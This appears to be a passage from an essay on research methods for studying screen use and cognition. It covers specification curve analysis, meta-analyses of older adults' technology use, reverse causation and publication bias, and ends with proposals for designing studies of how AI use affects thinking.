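Researchers using the same data make many choices that readers never see. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski measured how much these choices affect results in a 2019 study of screen use and adolescent well-being. Orben also presents the study in her thesis chapter *Improving Transparency*. It did not measure cognition, but studies of cognition involve similar choices about tests, exposures and confounders.

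Orben and Przybylski applied specification curve analysis to two US surveys and Britain's Millennium Cohort Study, with 355,358 adolescents in total. In this method, researchers list the defensible ways to measure the exposure and the outcome and to adjust for other differences, run a regression for each combination, and look at the whole range of results instead of choosing one.

The number of combinations grows very quickly. In the British study, teenagers answered 24 questions about their well-being, and parents answered 25 about their child. A researcher can average any selection of the teenagers' answers, which gives 2²⁴ − 1 measures, or any selection of the parents' answers, which gives 2²⁵ − 1. There were also six ways to measure technology use, and a choice of whether to include control variables. The total is

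(2²⁴ + 2²⁵ − 2) × 6 × 2 = 603,979,752.

Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004 of these analyses. The table shows the median coefficient for each survey. A value of −0.035 means that adolescents one standard deviation above average in technology use were 0.035 standard deviations lower in well-being.

| Survey | All analyses | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey (US) | −0.035 | −0.035 | −0.034 |
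| Monitoring the Future (US) | −0.005 | −0.013 | +0.001 |
| Millennium Cohort Study (UK) | −0.032 | −0.068 | −0.005 |

In the British data, adding controls removed more than nine-tenths of the association. The median association was −0.046 when teenagers rated their own well-being and almost zero when parents rated it. Unhappy teenagers may overestimate their screen use, or some other habit of answering may affect how teenagers report both screen use and well-being.

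Results also differed by type of screen use. In the British study, the median was −0.056 for social media and +0.013 for video games. Combining them would obscure a possible harm from social media by mixing it with a possible benefit from video games.

Selective choices of measures can make an association look stronger. A 2017 paper by Jean Twenge and colleagues reported on social media and well-being in Monitoring the Future. According to *Improving Transparency*, the paper's combination of measures gave a more negative result than 88% of the alternatives. This doesn't show that anyone chose the combination for that reason, but readers of the paper couldn't have known how unusual the result was. In her *Discussion* chapter, Orben adds that different measures of technology use agreed poorly, and that the usual retrospective questions had the most negative correlations with well-being.

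Orben and Przybylski also compared technology use with other parts of teenagers' lives. In the British data, wearing glasses had a more negative association with well-being (−0.061) than technology use did (−0.042). In one US survey, the association for eating potatoes (−0.042) was close to that for technology use (−0.049). Eating potatoes probably doesn't lower well-being, so ordinary differences between teenagers can evidently produce associations of this size. This doesn't prove that screens have no effect.

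The median of thousands of analyses isn't necessarily a good estimate of an effect. These analyses all compared people at a single point in time, so they couldn't show whether technology use or low well-being came first. Heavy screen use may also affect some of the controls, such as closeness to parents and attitudes to school, so adjusting for them could remove part of a real effect. Researchers should exclude analyses that make no causal sense, then use a specification curve to show how fragile a result is.

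### Older adults and the direction of cause

The results for older adults are much larger and point to benefit. The main evidence is Benge and Scullin's *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (2025), the meta-analysis of 57 studies mentioned in the first section. Participants' average age was 69 when the studies began. Users of digital technology had 0.42 times the odds of cognitive impairment that non-users had (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). In studies that tracked when people declined, users declined at 0.74 times the rate of non-users (0.66 to 0.84).

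If 20% of non-users are impaired, odds 0.42 times theirs would mean that about 10% of users are. A rate of decline 0.74 times as high would lower the figure only to about 15%. The two results come from different studies and outcomes, but the smaller benefit in studies that followed people over time to see who declined is what we would expect if some of the larger benefit came from people giving up technology because they were already impaired.

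The obvious objection is reverse causation. *The Critical Moderating Role of Cognitive Function in Digital Inclusion* cites earlier research in which processing speed and working memory predicted whether older adults took up technology and used it successfully. Someone in the early stages of dementia may also stop using a computer years before a doctor notices anything wrong.

An invented example shows how strong this bias could be. Among 1,000 older people, 200 have undetected early disease, and half of them use technology. Of the other 800, 80% use it. Technology has no effect on anyone's risk of impairment, but 60% of those with early disease later become impaired, compared with 5% of those without it.

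| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Early disease at the start | 100 | 100 |
| No early disease | 640 | 160 |
| Later impaired | 92 (12%) | 68 (26%) |

The users' odds of impairment are about 0.40 times those of non-users, slightly better than the figure in the meta-analysis.

Benge and Scullin's results remained significant after they accounted for demographics, income, education, health and signs of cognitive reserve, and when they kept only the highest-quality studies. In a later brief, *Does use of digital technologies help or harm* (2026), they say they also considered whether a study required people to use technology to take part, which could put non-users at a disadvantage. But none of these checks identifies everyone who was already declining, and Benge and Scullin call for research on whether the effect runs in both directions.

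A newer review found a weaker association. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function*, combined 25 studies and found that internet users had 1.49 times the odds of better cognition. Benge and Scullin's result is about 2.4 as an odds ratio. Wu and colleagues think the results differ partly because they counted only internet use, while Benge and Scullin also counted people who used several devices and may have been healthier to begin with.

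Publication bias may have inflated even the smaller figure. Small studies in the review tended to report larger benefits, as they would if journals had rejected small studies that found nothing. When Wu and colleagues estimated what the missing studies might have found, the figure fell from 1.49 to 1.11. This correction is rough because the studies also differed greatly for other reasons. The paper is also inconsistent. According to the text, excluding the weakest study hardly changed the result, but a figure caption gives the new result as 2.87.

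Wu and colleagues also describe a study by Li and others in which older adults who first went online during the follow-up later declined more slowly. This is closer to the evidence researchers need because it involves a change in use. But a person who learns to use the internet at 75 is probably in better cognitive health than one who tries and gives up. A stronger study would measure how quickly the same people declined before and after they went online.

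### Whether small effects matter

Sauce and colleagues argue that seemingly small effects can have important long-run consequences. If an exposure lowered every child's score by 0.1 standard deviations, parents would never notice. But the share of children scoring more than two standard deviations below the old average would rise from 2.3% to 2.9%, or about 24,000 more children in a birth cohort of four million.

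Small effects may also add up if they last from year to year. Nagata and colleagues suggest that longer studies may find stronger effects on memory, but two years of data can't show whether they would.

The true effects may also be larger than those measured, because random errors as large as those in the ABCD substudy would roughly halve a correlation. An average can also hide a few people who are harmed much more than the rest.

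These arguments are sound, but they apply equally to benefits such as the gains from gaming, and they don't help show that an effect is real. A coefficient of 0.03 could matter a great deal across a population if it were causal, but a slight difference between families could also account for all of it. Researchers who want to act on small effects need better evidence of causation than those who find large ones.

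### What a study of AI should do differently

The ABCD results are another reason to record what people do with a technology as well as how long they use it. Even the ABCD categories are too broad. Sauce and colleagues point out that "video games" covers both simple phone games and complicated multiplayer ones. Atalay and colleagues note that YouTube comments can work much like a social media feed, and conclude that the survey measures total engagement better than particular kinds of engagement. A study of AI should instead ask about delegation, keep those questions the same in every wave, and add new ones for new tools.

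The study also needs to begin before participants are exposed. ABCD did this fairly well for social media, almost by accident, because few nine-year-olds used it. But ABCD started too late for games, which about 87% of the children in Grund and Luciana's sample already played.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before seeing the results. This is difficult with open data because researchers can't convincingly prove they haven't already looked, as *Improving Transparency* points out. The organisers of a new cohort could solve this by releasing a random half of the data for exploration and withholding the other half. Researchers would register the analysis they settled on, and the organisers would run it on the withheld half. Something similar was possible in ABCD, because only about half of the two-year follow-up data was available when Sauce and colleagues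 did their research. The rest could have been used to test the gaming result.

Researchers should log AI use directly for at least some participants. People misremember how much time they spend, and the ABCD survey that Sauce and colleagues used also had "more than four hours" as its highest answer for each activity, so a child who played games for five hours and one who played for ten would give the same answer. Accurate records probably matter most for heavy AI users.

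Results should also be in units that a parent or teacher can understand. "Half a word fewer out of 15" is more informative than a coefficient, and it prevents both alarm and complacency about a result that is merely statistically significant. A study of AI use might report how many of ten planted errors people miss, or how many more hours of teaching heavy users need to catch up.

Screen time is an imperfect precedent because screens and AI can affect thinking in different ways. Screen researchers often worry about displacement, in which an hour of videos replaces an hour of reading. An AI assistant can replace a student's thinking during homework even if she spends the same amount of time on it. It can also explain a problem she is stuck on, which most television can't do. Screen time would be the same for both uses of the assistant, so no adjustment to the hours reported in the ABCD survey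 could distinguish them.

The likely outcomes also differ, because the main worries about AI concern complex skills. Small effects on word-list and mental-rotation tests therefore provide little reassurance about AI's effect on essay writing. They also aren't evidence that AI will do more harm, since good teaching can improve writing more easily than basic memory.

*Screen Time Is More than Just the Screen* reports that most of infants' media exposure is indirect, such as from a television someone else is watching, and cites evidence that background television is more common in poorer homes. A survey covering only what the child watched would miss most of this exposure, and would miss more in some families than in others. Indirect exposure to AI could create the same bias if, for example, poorer schools rely more on automated teaching while their pupils use chatbots less at home.
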